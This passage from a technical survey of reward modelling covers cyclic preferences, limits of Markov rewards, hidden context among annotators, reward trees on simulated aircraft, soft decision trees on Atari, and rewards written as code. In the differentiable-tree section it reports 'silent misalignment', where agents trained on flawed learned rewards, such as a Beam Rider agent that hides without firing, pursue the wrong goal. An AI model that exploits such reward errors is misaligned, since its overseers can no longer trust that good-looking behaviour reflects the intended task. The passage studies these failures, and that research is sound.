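To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues built cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated replies on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three replies in which, for example, A scored higher than B on honesty, B higher than C on helpfulness, and C higher than A on honesty. They labelled each pair by its own criterion, so the three preferences formed a cycle. The four resulting datasets had 216 to 363 instances each. After 50 passes through the training data, the vector model correctly predicted 100% of the test comparisons in all four. A Bradley-Terry model built on the same small language model correctly predicted 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

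Any ranking of three replies gets at most two of a cycle's three comparisons right, so a model that gives each reply a single score can reach at most 67% accuracy on cycles. Three of the four Bradley-Terry results are close to that limit. The test shows that vector models can learn cycles, but it provides no evidence that people have cyclic preferences, because the cycles came from switching criteria between comparisons. A single-score model could fit the same data if it took the criterion as an extra input. Only a cycle that persists when the criterion and the situation stay fixed requires a model whose output depends on both replies at once.

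The vector model's advantage is less clear on ordinary benchmarks. On RewardBench, which checks whether a model scores a better reply above a worse one, Zhang and colleagues report an average of 82.3% for the vector model and 74.9% for Bradley-Terry with a 2-billion-parameter base model, but 91.9% and 90.6% with an 8-billion-parameter one. A single pair cannot contain a cycle, so these gains are not direct evidence of cyclic preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports no gain at the larger size on the newer RewardBench 2, where Bradley-Terry scored 70.10% and the best vector model 70.08%.

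Huang and colleagues also found that the vectors can fail to represent a reply that is better than every member of a cycle. With two numbers per reply, each vector beats only those within the half-turn ahead of it. The vectors in a cycle point all around the circle, so no other vector can beat them all. Longer vectors solve particular cases, but for any fixed length there is some cycle that no reply can beat entirely. Their hybrid adds an ordinary reward to the vector score, so a high enough reward can put one reply above the whole cycle. It scored 70.95% on the same benchmark.

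A cycle also changes what training can aim for, because every reply in it loses to another. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a vector model's probabilities as defining a two-player game. The usual goal is then a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For a symmetrical three-way cycle, that policy gives each reply a third of the time.

### Rewards that depend only on the current state

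In reinforcement learning, the total reward for a sequence of actions is usually a sum over steps, often with later steps counting for less. Each step's reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state.

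For example, a robot alternates between two rooms, and in each it either plays music or stays silent. Its owner wants music in exactly one room and does not mind which. The total reward, V, is the sum of what the robot earns in the first room and what it earns in the second, so

V(first only) + V(second only) = V(both) + V(neither)

The two acceptable policies therefore cannot both have higher totals than the two unacceptable ones. This is the same additive condition as in the tea example, with two decisions in place of milk and lemon. A neural network could assign any reward to each state and action, but the totals would still satisfy the equation.

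Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, no Markov reward could express some of the sets. The share of sets that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) reply by proving that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can express preferences over sequences of events if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. Four come from classical expected utility theory and include the absence of cycles. The fifth is roughly that an earlier event may weaken a preference between two continuations but may not reverse it. The robot's owner violates this condition by preferring silence in the second room after music in the first, but music in the second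 room after silence in the first.

Enlarging the state to include what the robot did in the previous room solves the problem in this case, because the reward can then be 1 whenever the robot does something different and 0 otherwise. For the same reason, the problem does not arise within a chatbot's reply when the reward model takes the whole reply as input.

Another of the 2021 counterexamples is a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the robot never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reasonably reject this preference because both policies lead to identical events. They also exclude cyclic preferences, arguing that no coherent goal contains a cycle. That exclusion is less useful for reward models, because a designer can reject an incoherent goal but a reward model has to fit the choices people actually made.

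Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine three common kinds of task. For each, they require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in complex environments rarely finds the best one. This is stricter than requiring the reward to make one chosen policy optimal, which some Markov reward can always do if that policy is deterministic and does not change over time.

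With several objectives, they prove that a Markov reward can reproduce the desired ranking only if it follows a fixed weighted sum of the objectives. This excludes maximising the worse of two objectives, or maximising one when the other has passed a threshold. A taxi company might want the lowest average fare, provided that no more than 5% of trips arrive late. Whether one more late trip is acceptable depends on how often other trips are late, so scoring each trip separately cannot capture this preference, even if the score is based on the whole trip. Bowling and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the classical conditions, which such constraints can violate.

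A reward model that outputs several rewards for each action can handle constraints of this kind. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, accepts a policy if the total of each reward reaches its own threshold. In the two-room example, music earns a first reward of 1 and a second of −1, and silence earns 0 for both. With each step worth 90% of the one before, the first total is about 5 for music in one room, 10 for music in both, and 0 for silence. The second total is the negative of the first, so only the policies with music in one room meet thresholds of 2 for the first total and −8 for the second.

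The limit on risk aversion is easier to remove. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. They prove that, at the usual discount rates, a Markov reward cannot be replaced with another whose totals are, say, the square roots of the original ones for every sequence of states and actions. But if the state includes the total so far, each step's reward can be the increase in the square root of that total. Without discounting, the certain option is then worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66 on average.

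Their third kind of task, which they call modal, depends on what the system could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot might be instructed to make sure it can always return to its starting point. In any one building, a designer can list the places with no way back and penalise entering them. But no single reward over places and actions works in every building, because the same place may have a way back in one building and not in another. Giving the reward model an input that records whether a return route exists would solve the problem, but someone would have to compute that input for each new building.

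### Judgements pooled across people and situations

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effects of hidden context, its term for anything that influences people's answers but is missing from the reward model's inputs. Hidden context may be the identity of the person answering, the instructions that person received, or the day of the week.

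Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant then raises the average benefit by 3.2 units. But if all users choose the reply that is best for themselves, 80% pick the one that leaves the grant out, and its fitted reward is 1.39 higher than that of the reply that mentions it.

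More comparisons would not correct this. If the low-income users gained only 2 units, mentioning the grant would cause an average loss of 0.4, yet the answers would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no procedure can recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The fitted ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context acts like independent noise with the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every option. That condition fails here because the grant matters far more to some users than to others.

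They also show that if every pair comes up equally often, the standard fit instead ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others. Their proof allows every possible reward function, so it covers unrestricted networks. This ranking can contradict the majority. Suppose 60% of passengers rank three routes A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Route A beats each of the others 60% of the time. Route B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. The fitted reward therefore places B above A and predicts that 42% of passengers prefer A to B, when 60% do. Without route C, which is nobody's first choice, the fit would place A above B.

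Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for the same effect in a public dataset of chatbot comparisons. People had chosen the more helpful reply in half of the dataset and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of safe and harmful replies to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on the harmlessness half preferred the harmful reply in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for the model trained on the helpfulness half and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

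Recording which instruction each annotator followed would turn this hidden context into an ordinary input. For cases where nobody recorded it, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to give each reply a distribution of scores instead of a single score. They then measure the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between replies. In one version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined, suggesting that an input was missing. The distribution can also be used to choose replies more cautiously. In another version, ranking replies by the lowest 1% of their scores instead of the average cut the preference for harmful replies from 32.1% to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66.2%, two points below the standard model.

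A wide distribution shows that people disagree but doesn't identify the groups behind the disagreement. Suppose half of one population ranks three replies A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A. If each person compares just one pair, both populations split evenly on every pair. Asking each person for their favourite of the three would distinguish the populations, because nobody in the first would choose B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports more generally that identifying the mixture of preferences requires rankings of at least three replies. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) also argue that three-way comparisons are necessary, in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. If developers know which answers came from the same person, they can also estimate that person's preferences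 and add them as an input to the reward model, as Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) do in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*.

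## Trees and short programs tested against a known reward

When people do the judging, nobody knows the true reward, so it is hard to measure how much of it a reward model has missed. Many researchers therefore replace the person with a simulated judge, a program that answers every comparison using a reward formula hidden from the learning algorithm. They can then compare the learned reward with the hidden one, or train a system on the learned reward and score its behaviour with the hidden formula. Simulated answers cost almost nothing, so a team can collect thousands of them and repeat the process several times.

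The researchers also choose the hidden formula, and that choice can favour one class over another. For instance, a weighted sum suits a linear reward, and a formula made of thresholds suits a tree.

### How a reward tree is learned

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) introduced a way to learn reward trees from comparisons, and Bewley and colleagues revised it for a study of simulated aircraft. The judge compares whole trajectories (stretches of behaviour, such as 20 seconds of flight), but the tree must assign a reward to each moment, or timestep, within a trajectory. The revised method builds a tree from the comparisons in four stages.

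The method first estimates a total reward, or return, for each trajectory using the Bradley-Terry loss. This stage ignores the features, so a trajectory that usually wins its comparisons gets a high return regardless of what happened in it.

The next stage turns returns into leaf values. The method divides each trajectory's return equally among its timesteps, and the value of a leaf is the average share of the timesteps that fall in it. For example, suppose three trajectories of 20 timesteps have returns of −20, −40 and −10, which come to −1, −2 and −0.5 per timestep. If a leaf contains four timesteps from the first trajectory, two from the second and three from the third, its value is

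(4 × −1 + 2 × −2 + 3 × −0.5) / 9 ≈ −1.06

This rule is crude, because one disastrous second lowers the share of every other second in the same flight. With many flights the error mostly averages out, since those other seconds also resemble moments in good flights. Bewley and colleagues report that the rule was more robust than several more sophisticated ones. It can still go wrong in a leaf with little data. One of their trees had a leaf containing a single timestep from the eighth-best flight in the dataset, so the leaf had a high value even though the aircraft was much too far from its target at that moment.

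The third stage grows the tree from a single leaf. At each step the algorithm tries every available split of every leaf and keeps the best one. Bewley and Lecue chose the split that most reduced the variation in returns within the leaves, as CART does. The revised method chooses the split that most reduces the number of the judge's choices the tree would predict wrongly. Growth stops when no single split reduces this number further or when the tree reaches a size limit. The search is still greedy, so it can fail to learn a preference like the one about the lamp.

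Finally, the method prunes the tree by merging leaves one pair at a time until one leaf remains. From the resulting sequence of trees, it keeps the one that best balances accuracy and size. Later splits can make an earlier one redundant, so pruning can shrink a tree even without a penalty on size.

The method repeats these stages as new trajectories arrive. Bewley and Lecue added to the existing tree each time, but the later team found that poor early splits then persisted, so they regrow the tree from scratch.

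### The aircraft experiments

In the aircraft study, a simulated jet performs one of three tasks. In Follow, it turns and joins another jet on a straight course. In Chase, it pursues a jet that turns at random, without dropping below a safe altitude. In Land, it approaches a runway. A planning algorithm flies the jet by simulating possible actions over the next ten timesteps and choosing those with the highest learned reward.

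For each task, the simulated judge made 1,000 comparisons among 200 trajectories, and the researchers ran the whole process ten times with each kind of reward model. They measured the result with a regret ratio:

regret ratio = (direct − learned) / (direct − random)

All three terms are scores under the hidden reward. "Direct" is the score of a planner that uses the hidden reward, "learned" is that of a planner that uses the learned reward, and "random" is that of random flying. A ratio of 0 means the learned reward worked as well as the hidden one, and a ratio of 1 means it worked no better than random flying.

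The hidden formulas appear in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023). The table below gives the median regret ratio over the ten runs, with the best run in brackets.

| Task | Hidden reward | Neural network | Tree, splits chosen by prediction errors | Tree, splits chosen by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Weighted sum of distance, closing speed and difference in tilt | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
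| Chase | Penalties for straying from a distance of 20, losing sight of the target, rolling, and flying below 50 | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | Fifteen terms, four of them thresholds | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

A negative ratio means the planner did better with the learned reward than with the hidden one. This can happen because the planner looks only a short way ahead, and a learned reward may guide it better along the way.

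The networks had the lowest median regret in every task, but the better trees, with about 20 leaves, lost at most 12% of the distance between direct access and random flying. The gap between these trees and the networks was widest in Follow (0.120), where the hidden reward was linear, and smaller in Chase (0.070) and Land (0.036). One would expect this from a tree, which has to approximate slopes with steps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows as the true reward becomes more complex and nonlinear, but say that testing this would take further experiments. There are only three tasks, and they differ in much more than their formulas. The pattern is also weaker in the best runs, where the gaps were 0.067, 0.040 and 0.041.

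All three reward formulas are additive, with no interactions between features, although only the one for Follow is linear. In Chase, the penalty for low altitude is the same at any distance from the other jet, and each term in Land depends on one feature. The study shows that trees can handle curves and thresholds in a sum, but it does not test them on conditional preferences, which are the main reason to use them. It also does not compare them with a linear or additive reward model.

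The two kinds of tree in the table come from the same hypothesis class, but choosing splits by prediction errors instead of variance cut the median regret by more than half in Follow and by about two thirds in Chase. Much of the original method's regret therefore came from how it searched for a tree. Some of the remaining regret may also come from the search, or from setting leaf values by averaging instead of fitting them directly to the comparisons. It is unclear how much comes from the class itself, because there is no benchmark showing how well the best possible tree of the same size would do.

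In Follow and Land, the trees split by prediction error were better than the networks at predicting which option the judge preferred, but the networks had lower regret, so accurate prediction did not guarantee good flying. A predicted preference depends only on which option has the higher total reward, whereas the planner uses the reward at each moment. A tree's reward is constant within a leaf, so there it gives the planner no indication of how to improve.

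Bewley and colleagues also examined the best Chase tree, which had 17 leaves. It included the altitude threshold of 50, and the resulting planner broke that limit in only eight of 500 flights. But the tree missed the ideal distance of 20, since its lowest distance threshold was 43.3. The researchers suspect that the comparisons contained too little information about short distances. The hypothesis class did not cause the error, because a tree can easily test whether a distance is below 20. The tree also used features that the hidden formula lacks, such as how fast the gap was closing. Its regret ratio was still negative.

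A tree's structure also lets a reader trace a leaf's value to the comparisons behind it. In a simplified version of the Chase tree, the leaf for flying too low contained just 30 timesteps from four trajectories. In all 49 of the dataset's comparisons between a trajectory that visited this leaf and one that visited the neighbouring leaf, the judge preferred the one that avoided the low-altitude leaf.

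In further tests, the researchers cut the number of comparisons or trajectories to a quarter without a major drop in performance. Random errors in the judge's answers also caused no major drop until they affected around 20% of the answers. Networks still performed better than trees in most cases, but the gap tended to narrow as conditions became harder. This is consistent with the idea that a smaller class can have a lower estimation error, though the researchers repeated each test only five times.

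The 2023 paper reports the same regret figures, so it is not an independent replication. It does explain one of the changes to Bewley and Lecue's version. The original method had to clip the probabilities before solving for the returns, which biased the estimates, and switching to the Bradley-Terry loss avoids this. The researchers chose the reward models' 30 input features with help from aerospace engineers. These included every feature in the hidden formulas, so the experiments did not test the effect of missing inputs.

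### Trees with soft splits

A yes-or-no test gives gradient methods nothing to work with, because a small change in its threshold usually changes no prediction. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replace each test with a probability of going left:

P(left) = σ(β × (w · x + b))

Here x is the input, w and b are adjustable weights, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how sharp the split is. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching each leaf. The reward is then an average over all the leaves:

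r(x) = Σ P(reaching leaf) × value of leaf

Gradient descent can train the whole tree at once with the Bradley-Terry loss. After training, the designer can use either the average of the leaf values weighted by their probabilities (the soft output) or only the value of the most probable leaf (the hard output).

Suppose a tree has one test and two leaves, with the left leaf worth 1 and the right leaf worth 0. If an input goes left with probability 0.51, the soft output is 0.51 and the hard output is 1. If another input goes left with probability 0.49, the soft output is 0.49 but the hard output is 0. The soft output therefore rises gradually as behaviour improves, so a learning algorithm can detect small improvements that leave the hard output unchanged. But to explain a soft output, a reader has to consider every leaf. In a balanced tree with 16 leaves, that means 15 tests instead of the four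 along a single path.

Even the hard version is less readable than the aircraft trees, because each of its tests uses a weighted sum of all the inputs rather than a single named feature. When the inputs were images, the researchers had to interpret the tests by mapping the influential pixels or by looking at which images went left and which went right.

Kalra and Brown tried these trees in three settings. In CartPole, a simple simulation, a cart must balance a pole while staying on a short track. In the digit gridworlds, an agent moves between squares that show handwritten digits, and the hidden reward for each square is the value of its digit. The third setting is two Atari games, Breakout and Beam Rider, with screen images as inputs. The table gives average scores under the hidden reward. The Atari averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results because a few runs scored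 far above the rest.

| Test | Soft output | Hard output | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, usual start (maximum 200) | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 |
| CartPole, start at the edge of the track | 8.8 | 7.7 | 20.7 |
| Digits 0 to 3 (% of best possible) | 98.1 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Digits 0 to 9 (% of best possible) | 97.3 | 92.9 | 97.7 |
| Breakout, without / with branch penalty | 12.8 / 29.3 | 16.6 / 15.0 | 48.9 |
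| Beam Rider, without / with branch penalty | 94.9 / 30.2 | 64.1 / 7.6 | 254.9 |

The branch penalty encourages the tree to send inputs left and right equally often. The researchers added it after finding unreachable leaves in the first Atari trees.

In the gridworlds, soft outputs scored three to four percentage points higher than hard ones and came close to the network. The best tree in each Atari game used soft outputs, though without the penalty, hard outputs did better in Breakout. The results varied widely between runs. Kalra and Brown suggest that hard outputs do worse in complex games because the reward becomes too sparse, and leave the explanation for future work. Neither kind of tree matched the network in Atari on this measure.

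One training failure in the gridworlds looks like a limit of the class. The trees in the table have leaves that can take any value between a minimum and a maximum. In another version, each leaf chooses from a list of allowed values, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3. The leaf's soft output is an average of those values, so this version can represent everything the first can. Yet it reached only 71.7% of the best possible score with digits 0 to 3, and 79.6% with digits 0 to 9. With digits 0 to 3, the most probable value in every leaf was either 0 or 3, even after the researchers tried several remedies.

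### Errors that trees and networks shared

In CartPole, the hidden reward is 1 if the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. This is an "and" rule like the one for the stove, so, unlike the aircraft rewards, it contains an interaction. The trees appeared to learn the task perfectly or almost perfectly. But when Kalra and Brown plotted the tests in a tree, nearly all of them depended on the angle of the pole, and none captured the limits of the track.

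The training data caused this. The trajectories came from random actions, so the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the end of the track. Once the pole has fallen, the hidden reward is 0 wherever the cart is, so the comparisons contained almost no information about position. An interaction can hide a feature in this way because, while one condition fails, the judge's answers don't depend on the other.

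The error did no harm from the usual starting position, because a cart that balances its pole well tends to stay near the centre. When the researchers started the cart at the edge of the track, systems trained on the trees' rewards scored less than 9 out of 200, while a system trained on the hidden reward scored 172.0. The neural network's average of 20.7 came from a few good runs. Without the highest and lowest quarters of runs, its average was 8.8, about the same as the trees. The network had a much larger hypothesis class and failed in the same way, so enlarging the class would not have been enough to prevent the failure.

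The tree in this experiment was too small to represent the full rule. The acceptable region is a rectangle on a plot of position against angle, and the tree's three straight splits can form at most three of its four sides. Fixing the reward would require both a slightly larger tree and better data, such as comparisons in which the pole is upright and the cart is close to the edge.

Kalra and Brown call this kind of error silent misalignment because the trained system performs well and its behavior doesn't reveal that its reward is wrong. They found another case in Breakout, where the player earns points by hitting bricks with a ball. The tree gave higher rewards to screens with more missing bricks, and the researchers found no sign that it detected the hits themselves. Hits and missing bricks usually occur together, so the policy could still play.

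In Beam Rider, the error did affect behaviour. The screen flashes yellow both when the player destroys an enemy ship and when the player loses a life. One of the tree's tests sent screens with a yellow flash to a leaf worth 0, although destroying a ship should earn a reward. Systems trained on the trees' rewards moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive without firing, as did systems trained on the neural network's reward. As in CartPole, a more flexible class did not prevent the mistake, but the researchers could detect it in the tree, though not in the network, before training a policy. However, they knew the hidden reward, which makes such errors easier to recognise.

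### Programs and their inputs

Researchers have gradually automated more of the writing of reward programs. In 2022, Weichao Zhou and Wenchao Li proposed having an engineer write the structure of a reward program and an algorithm infer the missing details from expert demonstrations. Eureka, introduced in 2023, uses a language model to write the whole program, then revise it based on how well a policy trained on it performs. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) consider Eureka effective but say that it lacks interpretability and compositional structure, so a reward written as code can apparently still be hard for people to follow.

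More recent methods divide the work between a language model and a fitting procedure. In *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes the structure of a program that estimates a robot's progress through a task. A numerical search then sets the program's constants, such as thresholds and weights, and the language model revises the structure based on the results. The method needs only five successful demonstrations, using three to fit the constants and all five to choose between structures.

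Xu and colleagues tested the programs on eight simulated manipulation tasks. For each task, they collected ten successful trajectories, ten partly successful ones and ten made of random actions. They compared each program's ranking of these trajectories with the ranking from the simulator's own reward. The average rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they replaced the program with a neural network that had the same inputs and training objective, the correlation fell to 0.60.

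The network was slightly better at tracking progress through successful demonstrations, with a correlation of 0.99 against the program's 0.97, but it was weak at recognising failure. All five demonstrations succeed, so any function that rises steadily over time fits them well, including many that would also give high rewards to failed attempts. The program's structure ruled out many of these functions. A small class has this advantage when data are scarce, but the program also drew on the language model's general knowledge about the tasks, which the network lacked, and the experiment does not separate the two benefits. With objects in unfamiliar positions, the program's lead shrank to 0.57 against 0.52.

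The robot receives a reward for completing the task, plus the change in the program's estimate of progress at each step. Xu and colleagues prove that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged. A bad program can therefore slow learning but does not change the goal, so its errors do less harm than they would if the program were the entire reward.

None of these experiments varied program length while keeping the inputs the same, so they do not measure what is lost by keeping a program short. Several changed the inputs, with large effects. The program in the study by Xu and colleagues uses the positions of points that software tracks on the gripper and the objects. Tracking these points in two dimensions instead of three lowered the rank correlation from 0.80 to 0.68.

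In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) start with a fixed reward and train a neural network on a simulated judge's comparisons to correct it. The fixed reward can be a handwritten formula, code written by the language model GPT-5, or a network trained on demonstrations. On manipulation tasks, the version with GPT-5's code did best when object positions were available. With only camera images, the code could use the position of the robot's hand and the object's starting position, but not the object's current position, and the version with the network trained on demonstrations did best. Part of its advantage may come from its image-processing layers, which the researchers also reused in the policy.

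In tests on two tasks, the fixed rewards alone led to success rates of at most 60%, but adding the correction raised this to 100%. The correction worked even with a formula that rewarded only moving the hand toward the object and left out the goal. It also worked with a formula whose sign was reversed, because the correcting network takes the formula's output as an input and can learn to cancel it. This makes the reward harder to interpret, since someone who read only the formula could conclude the opposite of what the full reward encourages.

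A linear reward can fail even with the right variables if they come in a form it cannot use. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, have a language model write a small set of features as Python functions, then fit a weighted sum of them to comparisons. They tested the method on simulated pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic control, with two hidden rewards for each. In the insulin task, the learned rewards ranked trajectories much like the hidden ones, with rank correlations of 0.74 and 0.71. With the 96 raw variables in place of the written features, the correlations fell to 0.44 and 0.07.

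The raw variables include the blood glucose readings on which both hidden rewards depend. But a weighted sum of these readings can represent neither reward, because one applies a penalty when glucose falls below 70 and the other is a curved function of glucose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' explanation is instead that the many irrelevant variables led their algorithm to ask uninformative questions. Both problems may have contributed.

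The same study suggests that a short formula can still be hard to write from a description. The researchers gave a language model a detailed description of each hidden reward and asked it to write the whole program. For the traffic reward, which equals the average speed of all vehicles, its program ranked trajectories perfectly. For the curved glucose reward, the correlation with the hidden reward was only 0.21. That formula fits on one line apart from a penalty for the patient's death, but the description mentioned only a "non-linear transformation" and left out the constants. This suggests that fitting constants to data can matter more than allowing longer programs.

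These results support the view in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that program rewards are most practical in simulations and in environments with many sensors. Elsewhere, the variables a program needs are often noisy, incomplete or unavailable.

### From simulated judges to people

Researchers choose a simulated judge's preferences, so these experiments cannot show how often people's preferences contain interactions. The simulated judge also usually chooses in the way the fitting procedure assumes. In the aircraft study, for instance, both the judge and the reward models summed rewards over time. A person who judged a flight by its worst moment would violate that assumption even if a tree could represent the underlying reward exactly.

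Researchers can add errors to simulated judges, but these errors are usually simple. The aircraft judge sometimes chose at random or gave less weight to the early part of a flight. Cao and colleagues made their judge answer a fixed share of questions wrongly. With 10% wrong answers, a standard method succeeded in 16.0% of attempts at pressing a button, and their method with a handwritten formula succeeded in 98.8%. With 15% wrong answers, the rates fell to 2.3% and 46.0%. Human mistakes may follow patterns that neither judge's errors reproduce, such as consistently overlooking a feature that is hard to see.

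The judge in the study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues was further removed from a person. It compared imaginary trajectories, each described only by its total on every feature. The hidden reward could not score these directly, so the researchers fitted a substitute function to its ranking of 500 real trajectories. They later evaluated the learned rewards on the same 500 trajectories, which may make the results look better than they would on new ones. Some of the imaginary trajectories may also be physically impossible, and the researchers say they do not know whether people could judge them meaningfully.

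A few of these projects involved people. Bewley and Lecue used human as well as simulated feedback in their original work on reward trees. Cao and colleagues tested their method with five volunteers, who made a total of 400 comparisons between clips of a robot opening a window, and it learned faster than the standard method. However, the screen also showed each clip's total reward as a guide, so the volunteers' answers were not independent of the reward the experiment was meant to recover.

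As of 2023, the aircraft trees had not yet been tested with real experts. Bewley and colleagues expected different pilots to have different ideas of good flying, and proposed fitting a separate tree to each pilot and comparing the trees to find inconsistencies and biases.

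## Rewards whose weights change with context

A linear reward is easy to read because each feature has one weight, but a fixed weight cannot represent a feature whose importance depends on the situation. One remedy is to keep the sum and let the context set the weights:

r = w₁(context) × feature₁ + w₂(context) × feature₂ + …

The taxi program that counts minutes double on airport trips and dollars double on other trips has a reward whose weights change with context. In any one context the reward is linear, and a passenger could check its two weights. How much of the whole reward a person can understand depends on the rule that sets the weights for each context, which may be one line of code or a neural network with millions of parameters.

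### Features missing from the list

Changing the weights doesn't help if the reward lacks the feature a person cares about. Bobu and colleagues studied this problem with a robot arm that carries a cup along a planned path and adjusts its reward when a person pushes the arm. The robot estimates the path that the push suggests, compares its features with those of the planned path, and changes each feature's weight in proportion to the difference. This rule assumes that every push concerns a feature in the reward. In one example, the only feature was the cup's distance from the table, but the person pushed the arm to keep the cup upright. The robot changed its weight on distance anyway, and its path began to oscillate.

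To detect such cases, the robot compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount:

confidence = k / (2λ × (push² − gentlest push²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the assumed penalty on effort. Suppose a person lowers the cup with a force of 1.1 when a force of 1 would have been enough. The squares of these forces differ by 0.21. If the person instead pushes mostly sideways with a force of 5 and the cup drops by the same amount, the difference is 24, so the confidence is over 100 times lower and the robot barely changes its weights. This greatly reduces false learning, but the robot still cannot represent the wish to keep the cup upright.

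*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020) lets the person teach the missing feature. The person guides the arm from positions where the feature is strong to positions where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well away from it. The robot learns the feature from these movements and adds it to the weighted sum. This took less data than learning an entire reward from demonstrations, and the learned reward worked better in new situations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that people teach every feature separately, then teach the robot how to combine them.

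A feature taught this way is a neural network, but the person who taught it knows what it is supposed to measure. The extra driving feature that Katz and colleagues learned from people's choices is harder to interpret. For one driver, it combined heading, distance from the other car and staying on the road. For some drivers, it favoured turning right, but the hand-written heading feature had enough weight to cancel this, so someone who looked only at the learned feature would have misunderstood what those drivers wanted.

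Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, learn a reward without needing a list of features. Their reward is a neural network that takes the robot's state and any available features as input. It learned tasks more accurately than methods with listed features, particularly when the task was new or unexpected, but it has no feature weights to inspect.

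Lists of features remain common in robotics. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot identifies listed features that a person's demonstrations neglected and asks about them. In simulation, this beat standard question selection by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. The method still assumes that the list contains every relevant feature.

### Calibrated features

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues address features that are on the list but matter only in some situations, such as distance from a stove that may be hot or cold. They reshape each feature according to the situation before weighting it:

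r(state) = Σ weightᵢ × calibratedᵢ(featureᵢ, state)

Each calibrated feature is a small neural network with an output between 0 and 1. In the stove example, the output should be 1 everywhere when the stove is cold. When the stove is hot, the output should be 0 near it and 1 far away. If the feature has a weight of 4, moving away from the stove adds 4 points when it is hot and nothing when it is cold, which matches the true reward. The same feature with a weight of 2 could represent the preferences of someone who worries half as much about heat.

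Learning happens in two stages:

1. The robot shows a person two states and asks which one better respects a particular feature, given the context. The person can also answer that they are equal, which is how the robot can learn that distance doesn't matter near a cold stove. It trains each calibrated feature on these answers with a Bradley-Terry loss.
2. The robot then keeps the calibrated features fixed and asks which of two states the person prefers overall. These answers determine the weights.

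Each network receives the whole state, including the positions of all objects, so in principle one calibrated feature could represent almost any preference. The training questions, which concern one feature at a time, mainly determine what each feature represents. If each network responds only to its own feature and the context, the reward in any one situation is a sum of separate terms, one per feature. Such a reward cannot represent interactions between features, such as caring where a knife points only when the robot is close.

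The researchers tested the method on a simulated arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. Each setting had three features and two context variables, such as stove heat and the block's weight. For comparison, they trained neural networks to find a shared set of features that worked for up to 50 rewards. The table shows how often the learned rewards predicted new preferences correctly.

| Setting and context-dependent features | Calibrated features, 5 / 10 preference questions | Best alternative, 5 / 10 preference questions |
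|---|---|---|
| Block, stove distance only | 80.2% / 84.1% | 65.3% / 69.8% |
| Block, all three | 80.8% / 84.8% | 74.2% / 77.3% |
| Cup, all three | 80.7% / 82.4% | 71.4% / 72.6% |
| Utensil, all three | 79.3% / 82.3% | 75.4% / 77.5% |

The largest gain was 14.9 percentage points, and gains were generally smaller when all three features depended on context. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that their method needed about a tenth as many preference questions to reach the same accuracy. That count excludes the first stage, which took 100 questions for one context-dependent feature and 300 for three. The alternatives received the same number of questions in advance, so the comparison is fair, but the reduction applies only after someone has taught the features. The reduction is most useful if the robot reuses those features for several tasks or people.

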